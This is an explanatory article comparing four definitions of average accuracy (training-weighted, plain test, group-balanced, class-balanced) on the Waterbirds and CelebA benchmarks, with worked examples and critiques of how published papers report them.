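# How average accuracy is defined on Waterbirds and CelebA, and why it matters

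## The two datasets and the four numbers called average accuracy

Machine-learning researchers use the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA to test whether an image classifier relies on misleading cues. An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. On Waterbirds, the classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classes are blond and non-blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender. Researchers call a cue a spurious attribute when it correlates with the label in the training images but doesn't define it.

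Papers on these datasets usually report two numbers for each method. One is the accuracy on the kind of image the classifier handles worst, which everybody computes the same way. The other is an "average accuracy", and there are at least four ways to compute it. The same classifier can score about 97% by one of them and below 84% by another.

### Four groups of images in each dataset

Each dataset has two classes and two values of the spurious attribute, which make four groups, such as waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. Everything below depends on how many images each group has. These numbers differ a good deal between the datasets because Waterbirds was constructed artificially, while CelebA consists of existing photos.

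Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds from two older collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), whose photographs come with a species name and a pixel-level outline of the bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a database of scenes, using oceans and natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. The sample rows in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Waterbirds* include crested auklets on water backgrounds and one on a land background, all labelled "waterbird".

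In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. These two matching combinations are the majority groups, and the two mismatched ones are the minority groups. In the validation set (the images researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training) and the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues did this to have enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, whereas a test set of the same size with the training proportions would have had about 68.

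They did not have this freedom with CelebA, because they could not produce more photographs of the rare groups. They used the existing dataset with its official training, validation and test split, and chose two of its attributes, blond hair as the label and male gender as the spurious attribute.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the counts for every group:

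| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| | *Total* | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
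| | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| | *Total* | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The table gives 2,255 for each of the two landbird groups in the Waterbirds test set, where Hill and colleagues print 2,225. Their figure is almost certainly a misprint, because it would bring the test set's total to 5,734, while *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 5,794, which matches 2,255. Hill and colleagues also note that some Waterbirds images have wrong labels, but they use the standard, uncorrected labels.

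In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. In the test set, landbirds make up 77.8% of the images over either background, so the background gives no information about the bird. Calling the test set "balanced" is still misleading, because its classes are about as imbalanced as those of the training set, where landbirds make up 76.8% of the images.

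On CelebA, gender and hair color are still correlated in the test set. Among women, 24.2% are blond in training and 20.2% in the test set; among men, 2.0% and 2.3%. Gender is also a weaker cue than the background is on Waterbirds. The background alone is enough to guess most Waterbirds training labels, whereas on CelebA "non-blond" is the better guess for both women and men, and the correlation only makes blond men very rare. The word "minority" also fits CelebA awkwardly, because non-blond men are the smaller of the two groups in their class but still make up 41% of the training images.

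### One formula and four sets of weights

Let $a_g$ be the classifier's accuracy on the test images of group $g$. Every average accuracy in this literature then has the form

$$A=\sum_{g} w_g\,a_g,\qquad w_g\ge 0,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1.$$

The four numbers $w_g$ are the group weights. They say how much each group's accuracy counts, and the definitions differ in nothing else:

- The **training-weighted average** uses each group's share of the training set, $w_g=n_g^{\text{train}}/n^{\text{train}}$. The accuracies still come from test images; only the weights come from the training set.
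- **Plain test accuracy** is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. That amounts to $w_g=n_g^{\text{test}}/n^{\text{test}}$.
- The **group-balanced average** gives each of the four groups a weight of 1/4.
- The **class-balanced average** is the mean of two accuracies, one per class. Each class gets 1/2, and within a class each group counts in proportion to its test images.

Dividing the counts in the table above gives these weights, in percent:

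| Group | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0 | 38.9 | 25 | 25 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8 | 38.9 | 25 | 25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 11.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0 | 11.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Non-blond women | 44.0 | 48.9 | 25 | 28.2 |
| Non-blond men | 41.1 | 37.7 | 25 | 21.8 |
| Blond women | 14.1 | 12.4 | 25 | 46.6 |
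| Blond men | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25 | 3.4 |

So each dataset effectively has three averages, because a different pair of the four matches in each. On CelebA, the training-weighted average and plain test accuracy are nearly equal because the official test set is about as skewed as the training set. On Waterbirds, the group-balanced and class-balanced averages are exactly equal because each class has equally many test images on both backgrounds.

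How far apart can two averages of the same classifier be? Take two sets of weights $w$ and $v$, and let $D=\tfrac12\sum_g|w_g-v_g|$, which is the amount of weight that has to move between groups to turn one set into the other. The two averages then satisfy

$$|A_w-A_v|\;\le\; D\,\bigl(\max_g a_g-\min_g a_g\bigr),$$

because the worst that can happen is that all the moving weight goes from the best group to the worst one. Between the training weights and the plain test weights, $D$ is 45% on Waterbirds and 5% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure has a simple origin: the minority groups hold 5% of the training set and 50% of the test set. For a classifier whose best and worst groups are 60 points apart, the two averages can differ by as much as 27 points on Waterbirds and by at most 3 on CelebA.

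Suppose a Waterbirds classifier correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Suppose also that a CelebA classifier correctly classifies 96% of non-blond women, 99% of non-blond men, 86% of blond women and 45% of blond men.

| Invented classifier | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced | Class-balanced | Worst group |
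|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 96.9 | 86.8 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 60 |
| CelebA | 95.4 | 95.4 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 45 |

On Waterbirds, the ten-point difference between the first two columns comes almost entirely from the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds. The further drop to 83.5 comes from how the two classes are weighted. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the weight in plain test accuracy and 50% in the balanced averages, so the two measures differ by 0.278 times the gap between landbird accuracy (89.5% here) and waterbird accuracy (77.5%). A classifier equally accurate on both kinds of bird would get the same score on both measures, however heavily it depended on backgrounds.

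A more extreme case is a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" over water and "landbird" over land. Its training-weighted average on Waterbirds is 95.0%, and its other three averages are each 50%.

### Worst-group accuracy, ERM and group DRO

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four $a_g$. The formula for the averages gives this number when all the weight is on the worst group, and no choice of weights can give a lower average for the same classifier.

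The two training methods that come up most often in these comparisons have a similar relationship. Both work with a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output strays from the correct label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, and it minimises the average loss over all training images. If $L_g$ is the average loss on the training images of group $g$, and $p_g$ is the group's share of the training set, then

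$$\text{ERM minimises } \sum_g p_g L_g,\qquad\text{group DRO minimises } \max_g L_g.$$

The weights in the ERM objective are the training weights from the table. Waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight, so a network can do poorly on that group while barely increasing its objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues motivate it as protection against every possible mixture of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Minimising the worst mixture's loss is therefore the same as minimising the worst group's loss. Training requires the group label of every training image, but the trained classifier does not use group labels to make predictions.

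A large network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss on any group, so it satisfies both the ERM and group DRO objectives. In 2019 experiments with ResNet-50, a standard image network, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA under ordinary settings. With a much stronger penalty on large network parameters, which kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

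### Conflicting names

Most of these quantities have no standard name in the literature. Sagawa and colleagues use "average accuracy" on Waterbirds to mean the training-weighted average, which they describe in an appendix. They reweighted to estimate accuracy on data with the training set's mixture of groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, call this reweighting the common practice but use "Acc" for plain test accuracy, because some of their experiments have different groups in training and testing.

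"Balanced accuracy" is a worse term, because it has two plausible meanings. Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark SubpopBench compares 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, use it for the mean of the class accuracies. They call accuracy on a group-balanced dataset "adjusted accuracy". *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for removing the training images most responsible for a classifier's failures on its weak groups, defines "balanced accuracy" as the mean of all group accuracies. This is the same quantity as SubpopBench's "adjusted accuracy". The class mean and the group mean are equal on Waterbirds, so a mix-up would go unnoticed there. On CelebA, the invented classifier above has a balanced accuracy of 90.3% under the SubpopBench definition and 81.5% under the D3M definition.

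Jain and colleagues add that their balanced accuracy equals average accuracy if all groups in the test set have the same number of examples. That is true, but neither test set has equal-sized groups. Waterbirds comes closer, with 2,255 images in each landbird group and 642 in each waterbird group.

Jain and colleagues use the CelebA portraits for two tasks. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task described above. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies each portrait as "young" or "old", and gender is again the spurious attribute. Jain and colleagues subsampled the CelebA-Age training set so that majority images outnumber minority images four to one. The weights in this section apply only to the hair-colour task.

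Published results for ERM show how much a reported average can depend on its definition. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average of 97.3%, while Jain and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% and a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Jain and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-18, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect a real difference in performance. But the invented classifier, whose worst-group accuracy is 60%, shows nearly the same gap between the same two definitions.

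When a paper doesn't define its average accuracy, readers can sometimes infer the definition from the reported numbers. Suppose a classifier has 60.0% accuracy on one Waterbirds group. Each group holds at least 11.1% of the test images, so the classifier gets at least 4.4% of the whole test set wrong, and its plain test accuracy cannot exceed 95.6%. Its group-balanced and class-balanced averages cannot exceed 90%. A reported average of 97.3% would therefore have to be training-weighted. An average below these limits is compatible with several definitions. The check can rule out less on CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues report an ERM average of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Those figures rule out only the group-balanced average, which could be at most 85.3%.

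## The case for weighting by training-set proportions

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set to measure accuracy on the rare combinations of bird and background. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set undoes that balancing in the reported average. The weighted average estimates in-distribution accuracy, which is how often the classifier would be right on new images in the same proportions as the training data. This is what "test accuracy" usually means in machine learning, where the test set is normally a random sample from the same source as the training set.

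### Measuring each group, then weighting back

Statisticians call this procedure stratified estimation, and pollsters use it. A pollster who wants to learn about a small region as well as the whole country interviews far more people in that region than its population would justify, then weights each region by its true population share to compute the national figure. On Waterbirds, the four groups correspond to the regions and the training mixture to the country.

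Write $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the training set and $\alpha_g$ for the classifier's true accuracy on that group, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images. In-distribution accuracy is then $\sum_g p_g\alpha_g$. The measured accuracy $a_g$ is an unbiased estimate of $\alpha_g$ whether the test set has 60 images of the group or 6,000, so $\sum_g p_g a_g$ is an unbiased estimate of in-distribution accuracy for any mixture of test images. The number of test images $n_g$ affects only the precision:

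$$\mathrm{SE}(a_g)=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_g(1-\alpha_g)}{n_g}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\Bigl(\sum_g p_g a_g\Bigr)=\sqrt{\sum_g p_g^2\,\frac{\alpha_g(1-\alpha_g)}{n_g}}.$$

In practice, one substitutes the measured $a_g$ for the unknown $\alpha_g$. These standard errors account only for the random selection of test images and omit variation between training runs, which can be larger. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained each of seven methods five times with its best settings, and the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points across methods.

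In one of their comparisons, Sagawa and colleagues report that ERM correctly classified 63.7% of waterbirds on land, its worst group on Waterbirds. The test set has 642 such images, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.637\times0.363/642}$, or 1.9 points, matching the figure they give. A test set with the training set's proportions would have only about 68, which would raise the standard error to 5.8 points and give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 75%. Collecting 642 at those proportions would take about 55,000 test images, and the whole dataset has only 11,788.

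Balancing the test set barely reduces the precision of the average. Checking this requires the accuracy on all four groups, which few papers report. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ERM network it uses for comparison has accuracies of 99.3% on landbirds on land, 73.3% on landbirds on water, 72.6% on waterbirds on land and 96.3% on waterbirds on water. With these values, the standard error of the training-weighted average is 0.21 percentage points on the actual test set, against 0.20 on a skewed one of the same size. The difference is small because most of the images that balancing removes are landbirds on land, where the network is almost always right and a smaller sample is enough.

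The precision is worse on CelebA, where ERM's 47.8% accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set has a standard error of 3.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues handled small groups differently on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They pooled the available data and randomly assigned half of it to validation and testing, which gave them more examples of the rare groups. This didn't change the group proportions, so the average needed no correction.

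They acknowledge that balancing the Waterbirds validation set departs from typical practice. Someone with real data might set aside a random part of the training images for validation. A random set the same size as the Waterbirds validation set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, so choosing a network's settings by its worst-group accuracy would be much noisier.

### The same meaning on both datasets, and in ERM's own terms

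The best argument for weighting by training-set proportions is that it gives "average accuracy" the same meaning across datasets. Plain test accuracy already estimates in-distribution accuracy on CelebA, but not on Waterbirds. If a results table reported plain test accuracy for both, the two averages would not be comparable, because the misleading cue still predicts the label in CelebA's test set but not in that of Waterbirds.

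The training-weighted average also gives each group the same weight as the ERM objective does, but it measures accuracy on new images instead of loss on training images. A researcher who replaces ERM with a robust method stops optimizing that objective to get better results on the weak groups, and the fall in this average measures how much accuracy they lose by doing so. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for ERM and 93.3% for JTT on Waterbirds. If those averages are training-weighted, switching from ERM to JTT would lead to four more mistakes per hundred new images with the same group proportions as the training set.

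We should expect some of that loss from a classifier that stops using the background, because the background is a very good clue to the bird's class in the training mixture. The other three averages can't measure this loss on Waterbirds because they weight the two backgrounds equally within each class, which leaves the background with no information about the bird.

ERM is not guaranteed to score highest on this measure, because a large network can fit the training images in many ways that give different predictions on new images. Under ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues found group DRO slightly ahead on Waterbirds, at 97.4% against 97.3%. The average is therefore a fair way to measure any accuracy lost by replacing ERM with another method, but there may be no loss.

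### Papers that use training weights

Later papers have kept this convention, but often don't state it clearly. Liu and colleagues label their column "Avg Acc." and give no formula, but the definition can be inferred from their group accuracies. On Waterbirds, the four ERM accuracies average 97.3% when weighted by the training shares, which matches the figure they report. Plain test accuracy would have been 85.9%, and the group-balanced average 85.4%. The same check is inconclusive on CelebA, where the training weights give 95.57% and the test weights 95.51%. They report 95.6%, and the group accuracies are rounded to one decimal, so either set of weights could have produced it.

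Another reason to expect training weights in that paper is that Liu and colleagues used the ERM and group DRO code released by Sagawa's team, and copied the group DRO results for Waterbirds and CelebA directly from the earlier paper. With any other definition, their own results would not have been comparable with the copied ones. A convention can spread from paper to paper this way without anyone writing it down.

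Kim, Lim and Song (2022) state how they compute average accuracy in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, which proposes a variant of group DRO that trains networks to keep their loss low on every group when their parameters change slightly. For Waterbirds, their appendix describes a weighted average that uses "the group distribution from the training set". They apply no weights for CelebA because, they say, its test set has the same group distribution as its training set, which is approximately true.

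The reason Kim and colleagues give for the weighting is less convincing. They say it mitigates the uncertainty in estimating group accuracies, because Waterbirds has so few minority images. But that uncertainty is the reason for balancing the test set, not for weighting the average. Weighting does produce a precise number. With the ERM accuracies above, the standard error is 0.21 points for the training-weighted average, 0.43 for plain test accuracy and 0.53 for the group-balanced average. But the three estimate different quantities, and precision is a poor reason to prefer one quantity to another. The training-weighted average is precise largely because it gives little weight to the groups on which the classifier is unreliable.

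*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to guard against changes within groups as well as changes in their proportions. Its main text has the clearest recent statement of the definition, describing average accuracy as a weighted average in which "the weights are proportional to the group sizes in the training data". The paper's ERM figures for Waterbirds, an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%, fit that definition. They rule out plain test accuracy, which could be at most 95.9% with a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%.

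Jo and colleagues also report results for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a network. The version they list has a Waterbirds average of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. We can't tell from these two numbers which definition of average accuracy was used, because a classifier with that worst-group accuracy could have a plain test accuracy as high as 98.9%. Jo and colleagues give one definition for the whole column, but a figure copied from another paper keeps that paper's definition.

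### The mixture is artificial

The obvious complaint is that nobody's photographs come in this mixture. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% themselves, and they released scripts that let others build Waterbirds with different group sizes. The choice matters for the reported number. Suppose the ERM network from *Just Train Twice* kept its four group accuracies while the share of matching backgrounds in each class changed. Its training-weighted average would be 97.3% at a share of 95%, 96.1% at 90% and 93.5% at 80%. (A network trained on one of those other mixtures would also have different group accuracies, probably better ones on the minority groups.)

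So 97.3% doesn't indicate how well the network would recognise birds in somebody's photo collection. The objection is weaker when comparing methods, because every method learned from the same 95% mixture, which is as much a fixed condition of the experiment as the number of training images. Changing the weights doesn't remove the artificiality, because the designers also chose the even split of backgrounds in the test set.

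A more serious version of the complaint is that researchers working on robust training, as Jo and colleagues put it, usually assume that they have no reliable knowledge of the group proportions at test time. They therefore seem to have little reason to report an average for one particular set of proportions, especially the one most favourable to a classifier that relies on the background. But the average weighted by training proportions shows how a classifier performs if the proportions stay the same, while worst-group accuracy shows how it performs if every image comes from the group it handles worst. Someone deciding whether to adopt a robust method would want to know both how much accuracy it loses in the first case and how much it gains in the second. Neither number measures performance after a moderate change, such as a shift from 95% matching backgrounds to 70%.

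### Failures on 5% of the data barely show

If a classifier's accuracy on images of waterbirds on land fell by ten points, its training-weighted average would fall by 0.12 points, which is less than the standard error. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after one pass through the Waterbirds training set, the network's average accuracy was 93.8% even though its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

Jo and colleagues provide an example on CelebA. They built a version in which the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO was 59.8% on this version, against 89.3% on the original dataset, while its average was 92.4% against 92.6%. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so even a 30-point drop on them takes less than 0.3 points off the average. (Strictly, the average on this altered dataset no longer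 estimates in-distribution accuracy, because training weights correct only the proportions of the groups and can't correct a change in the images within a group.)

The usual reply is that papers report worst-group accuracy to show disparities between groups. Jo and colleagues concede that the average offers "less visibility into group-specific disparities" and report both figures side by side. This mostly justifies including the average in a results table, but it doesn't justify using the average to choose between networks. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings for CelebA once by worst-group accuracy on the validation images and once by average accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy was 81.1% when they chose by worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when they chose by the average. They don't say which weights the validation average used, but the training-weighted and plain averages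 are nearly the same on CelebA, so the result counts against choosing by either. Papers that report training-weighted averages generally avoid this problem by choosing their networks by worst-group validation accuracy.

Average and worst-group accuracy together still omit information, because Waterbirds has two minority groups and worst-group accuracy describes only one of them. The same ERM network's worst group is waterbirds on land, at 72.6%. Its accuracy on landbirds on water could be anywhere from 72.6% to 100% without changing the worst-group figure, and the average would move by only about one point over that range. A reader with only these two numbers would have trouble telling whether a network has one weak group or two. Printing all four group accuracies, as Liu and colleagues did for ERM, solves this and lets the reader compute whichever average they prefer.

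### Counts under the wrong names

One practical weakness of training weights is that the researcher has to match each count to the right group, which plain test accuracy doesn't require. In a well-known paper showing that simply balancing the training data competes with more elaborate methods, Idrissi and colleagues give a table of Waterbirds training counts with both the bird names and the background names swapped. Under their labels, the training set has 3,682 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds, and the smallest group is 56 landbirds on water.

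Other papers confirm that this is a mistake. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues say that waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but with the swapped labels they would make up 77%. The table below applies both sets of counts to the ERM accuracies from *Just Train Twice*.

| Group | ERM accuracy (%) | Correct training count | Count under swapped names |
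|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 99.3 | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 73.3 | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6 | 56 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.3 | 1,057 | 3,498 |
| *Weighted average (%)* | | *97.3* | *95.8* |

The average falls by 1.5 points, which is about seven times its standard error and enough to change a ranking. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for CVaR DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the training images. Anyone who copied this figure and weighted their own ERM results with the swapped counts would rank ERM below CVaR DRO.

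The error is limited because swapping both names leaves the matching combinations with 95% of the weight. It is about 0.51 times the accuracy gap between the two majority groups, plus 0.03 times the gap between the two minority groups, so it is close to zero for a classifier that does equally well on both majority groups. Swapping only the bird names would be far worse, because it would give the largest weight to waterbirds on land, and the average in the table would be 74.0%.

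The mistake does not affect the main results of Idrissi and colleagues. They report only worst-group accuracy for each method, and the lowest of the four group accuracies is the same whatever the groups are called.

The correct group counts also depend on which version of the labels a paper uses. Jo and colleagues note that three species labelled "waterbird" are landbirds, and they repeat part of their comparison with corrected labels. The correction moves training images from the waterbird groups to the landbird groups, so anyone who uses the corrected dataset has to recount the groups before computing a training-weighted average.

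## The case for plain accuracy on the test images as supplied

Plain test accuracy needs none of this bookkeeping. It is also what most people understand by "test accuracy", and general-purpose software computes it. For example, the user guide for *accuracy_score*, a function in the Python library mlxtend, defines "overall" accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of samples.

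Specialised code can define average accuracy differently. SpuCo, a toolkit for research on spurious correlations, has an evaluator whose `average_accuracy` property returns a weighted average of the group accuracies. The user supplies the weights, so two people can use the same property and report different averages.

Plain accuracy also doesn't require group labels. ImageNetBG, one of the 12 datasets in Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench benchmark, tests reliance on image backgrounds but has no background labels. Of the four averages, researchers can compute only plain accuracy and the class-balanced average on this dataset.

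### Accuracy under a shift in backgrounds

On Waterbirds, plain accuracy is accuracy on test images where the background carries no information about the bird, but 78% of the birds are still landbirds. The classifier was trained on images where 95% of backgrounds matched the bird, so this is accuracy under a distribution shift. The shift exists "by construction", according to Hugging Face's dataset card. Nearly all of it is in the backgrounds, since the class proportions hardly change.

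The shift changes how much a classifier gains by relying less on the background. Suppose a training method lowers accuracy on matching images and raises it on mismatched ones, and that the loss and the gain are each the same size in both classes. Plain accuracy rises whenever the gain is larger than the loss. The training-weighted average rises only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss, because matching images have 95% of its weight. A method that loses 2 points on matching images and gains 15 on mismatched ones raises plain accuracy by 6.5 points and lowers the training-weighted average by about 1 point.

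However, requiring that the background carry no information about the bird doesn't fully determine the average accuracy. Land backgrounds could make up 80% of the images for both kinds of bird, or 20% for both, and either would meet the requirement. The ERM network from *Just Train Twice*, whose four group accuracies appear above, would score 90.4% in the first case and 81.4% in the second. Its plain accuracy is 85.9%. It scores higher with more land backgrounds because most of the birds are landbirds, which it classifies very well over land.

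The same calculation splits the network's drop from a training-weighted accuracy of 97.3% to a plain accuracy of 85.9% into two parts. Land backgrounds make up 74.1% of the training images. Keeping that share but removing the correlation between bird and background gives an accuracy of 89.5%, so about 8 of the 11 points come from removing the correlation. The rest come from making water backgrounds more common than in training.

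The large share of landbirds also makes low scores easy to misread. A program that answers "landbird" to every image has a plain accuracy of 77.8%. Roder and Schweighofer tested general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them on it, and report 60.0% for CLIP, which matches images to text, and 64.1% for SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects. Both scores are well below 77.8%, although they look somewhat better than guessing.

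### One column header, two quantities

On CelebA, plain accuracy is close to in-distribution accuracy. Hill and colleagues use four benchmarks, including CelebA, and point out that only Waterbirds has a distribution shift between the training set and the held-out data.

A results table with one "average accuracy" heading for both datasets can therefore contain two different quantities, even if its authors computed every entry the same way. The 2023 SubpopBench results are an example. All the networks below are ResNet-50s, and DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced data.

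| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 84.1 | 69.1 | 95.1 | 62.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.8 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |

Both robust methods have a higher average than ERM on Waterbirds and a lower one on CelebA. The two averages give very different weight to the groups that robust training helps, so this contrast need not mean that robust training suits birds better than faces. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA test images, so raising accuracy on them by 26 points adds 0.2 points to the average. The same gain on waterbirds on land would add 2.9 points to the Waterbirds average.

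Yang and colleagues themselves caution that robustness to such shifts costs "overall accuracy on the training distribution". Their Waterbirds column can't show that cost.

The difference also matters when researchers use plain accuracy on validation images to choose between networks, because each validation set has roughly the same mixture as its test set. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with choosing the network that has the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by plain accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 18.6 on CelebA. The losses varied between algorithms, with standard deviations of about 12 points on both datasets, but the larger average loss on CelebA is what one would expect if only the Waterbirds average penalises reliance on the cue.

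### Papers that use plain accuracy

Two of the papers that use plain accuracy define it in print. Yang and colleagues list "Avg Accuracy" without a definition in the main text of their published paper, but they define it in the appendix as "the accuracy over all samples". Their numbers fit this definition. If the 84.1% for ERM on Waterbirds were training-weighted, the network would have to misclassify more than 10% of landbirds on land, the largest group in its training data, but the ERM network in *Just Train Twice* misclassified 0.7% of them.

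Roder and Schweighofer write that they use "the standard accuracy Acc on the full dataset", and their experiments show why they abandoned training weights. They trained each method once on the full Waterbirds training set and once without the 240 images whose backgrounds don't match the bird. The second training set contains no minority-group images, so an average weighted by its group proportions would leave out every test image that could expose reliance on the background. Plain accuracy includes those test images, and for ERM it fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. The lower score also confirms that they didn't use the original training weights. With those weights, 68.4% would mean that the network misclassified about 30% of the matching images, which is implausible because it had trained only on images of that kind.

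They also use plain accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, to avoid using information about the spurious attribute. This rule needs no group labels, but it still depends on some group information. Sagawa and colleagues used the background labels to split the validation backgrounds evenly, and plain accuracy on such images already favours networks that rely less on the background.

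A shared definition isn't enough to make results from different papers comparable. Both papers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the full Waterbirds training set, but their plain accuracies were 84.1% and 93.6%, a difference of 9.5 points. Their training and selection procedures differ, and such choices can evidently change the average as much as using a robust method does.

For a third paper, the definition has to come from the numbers. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, present a statistical method that adapts a classifier to a new population using unlabelled examples from it. They treat the Waterbirds training set as the old population and the combined validation and test sets, 6,993 images, as the new one. Their table has an "Accuracy" column with no formula, but it also gives recall $r$ (the share of waterbirds that the classifier finds)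 and precision $p$ (the share of its "waterbird" answers that are correct). If waterbirds are a share $\pi$ of the images, plain accuracy must be

$$1-\pi(1-r)-\pi r\left(\frac1p-1\right),$$

where the two subtracted terms are the missed waterbirds and the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. With $\pi=0.222$, the formula reproduces the printed accuracy of all four methods in the table to within rounding. For the classifier that ignores the shift, $r=0.575$ and $p=0.431$ give 0.738, whereas its class-balanced average would be about 0.68. Cheng and colleagues call the test set "balanced across all bird-background combinations", which is wrong about the classes. Their own estimate of the share of waterbirds in the new population is 22.2%.

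The evidence is weakest for *Attention IoU* (2025), in which Serianni, Zhu and colleagues measure which parts of an image a network relies on. They describe the Waterbirds validation and test sets as "unbiased", because a bird's background matches it half the time, and say they computed "overall accuracy" and per-group accuracy on the test set. They give no formula, so only the wording suggests plain accuracy. It would be a sensible choice for their experiment, in which the share of matching backgrounds in training ranged from 50% to 100%, because it weights the groups the same way for every network. Group weights based on training proportions would change from one network to the next.

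For all four papers, the evidence is what the authors print, not their evaluation code.

### Does it add anything to worst-group accuracy?

On Waterbirds, a classifier that stops relying on backgrounds tends to improve on both plain accuracy and worst-group accuracy. A table with these two numbers might therefore measure robustness twice without showing how much accuracy the classifier loses on data like the training set. For the most robust classifiers, reporting both numbers adds very little because they are so close. In the SubpopBench table, DFR's average is only 1.3 points above its worst-group accuracy.

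For other classifiers, the two numbers can differ considerably. Three SubpopBench methods that rebalance training in different ways show this on Waterbirds:

| Method | Plain accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| SqrtReWeight | 88.7 | 78.6 |
| ReWeightCRT | 91.2 | 78.4 |
| CBLoss | 91.3 | 86.2 |

The first two are equally accurate on their worst group, but ReWeightCRT classifies about 145 more of the 5,794 test images correctly. The last two have almost the same plain accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ by nearly 8 points. The standard deviations across training runs are 0.7 points or less for all six figures, so these differences are probably not noise.

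Someone who expects backgrounds to vary has a good reason to want the plain figure. Worst-group accuracy can describe as little as 11% of the Waterbirds test images, and they also have to deal with the classifier's mistakes on the rest. Accuracy under the training mixture would mislead them. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, trained five small networks with ERM and then moved waterbirds from their water backgrounds to new ones, keeping the bird unchanged. The networks classified 93.2% of them correctly over other water backgrounds and 40.6% over land. At those rates, the networks would get 90.6% of such birds right if 95% appeared over water, but 66.9% if half did.

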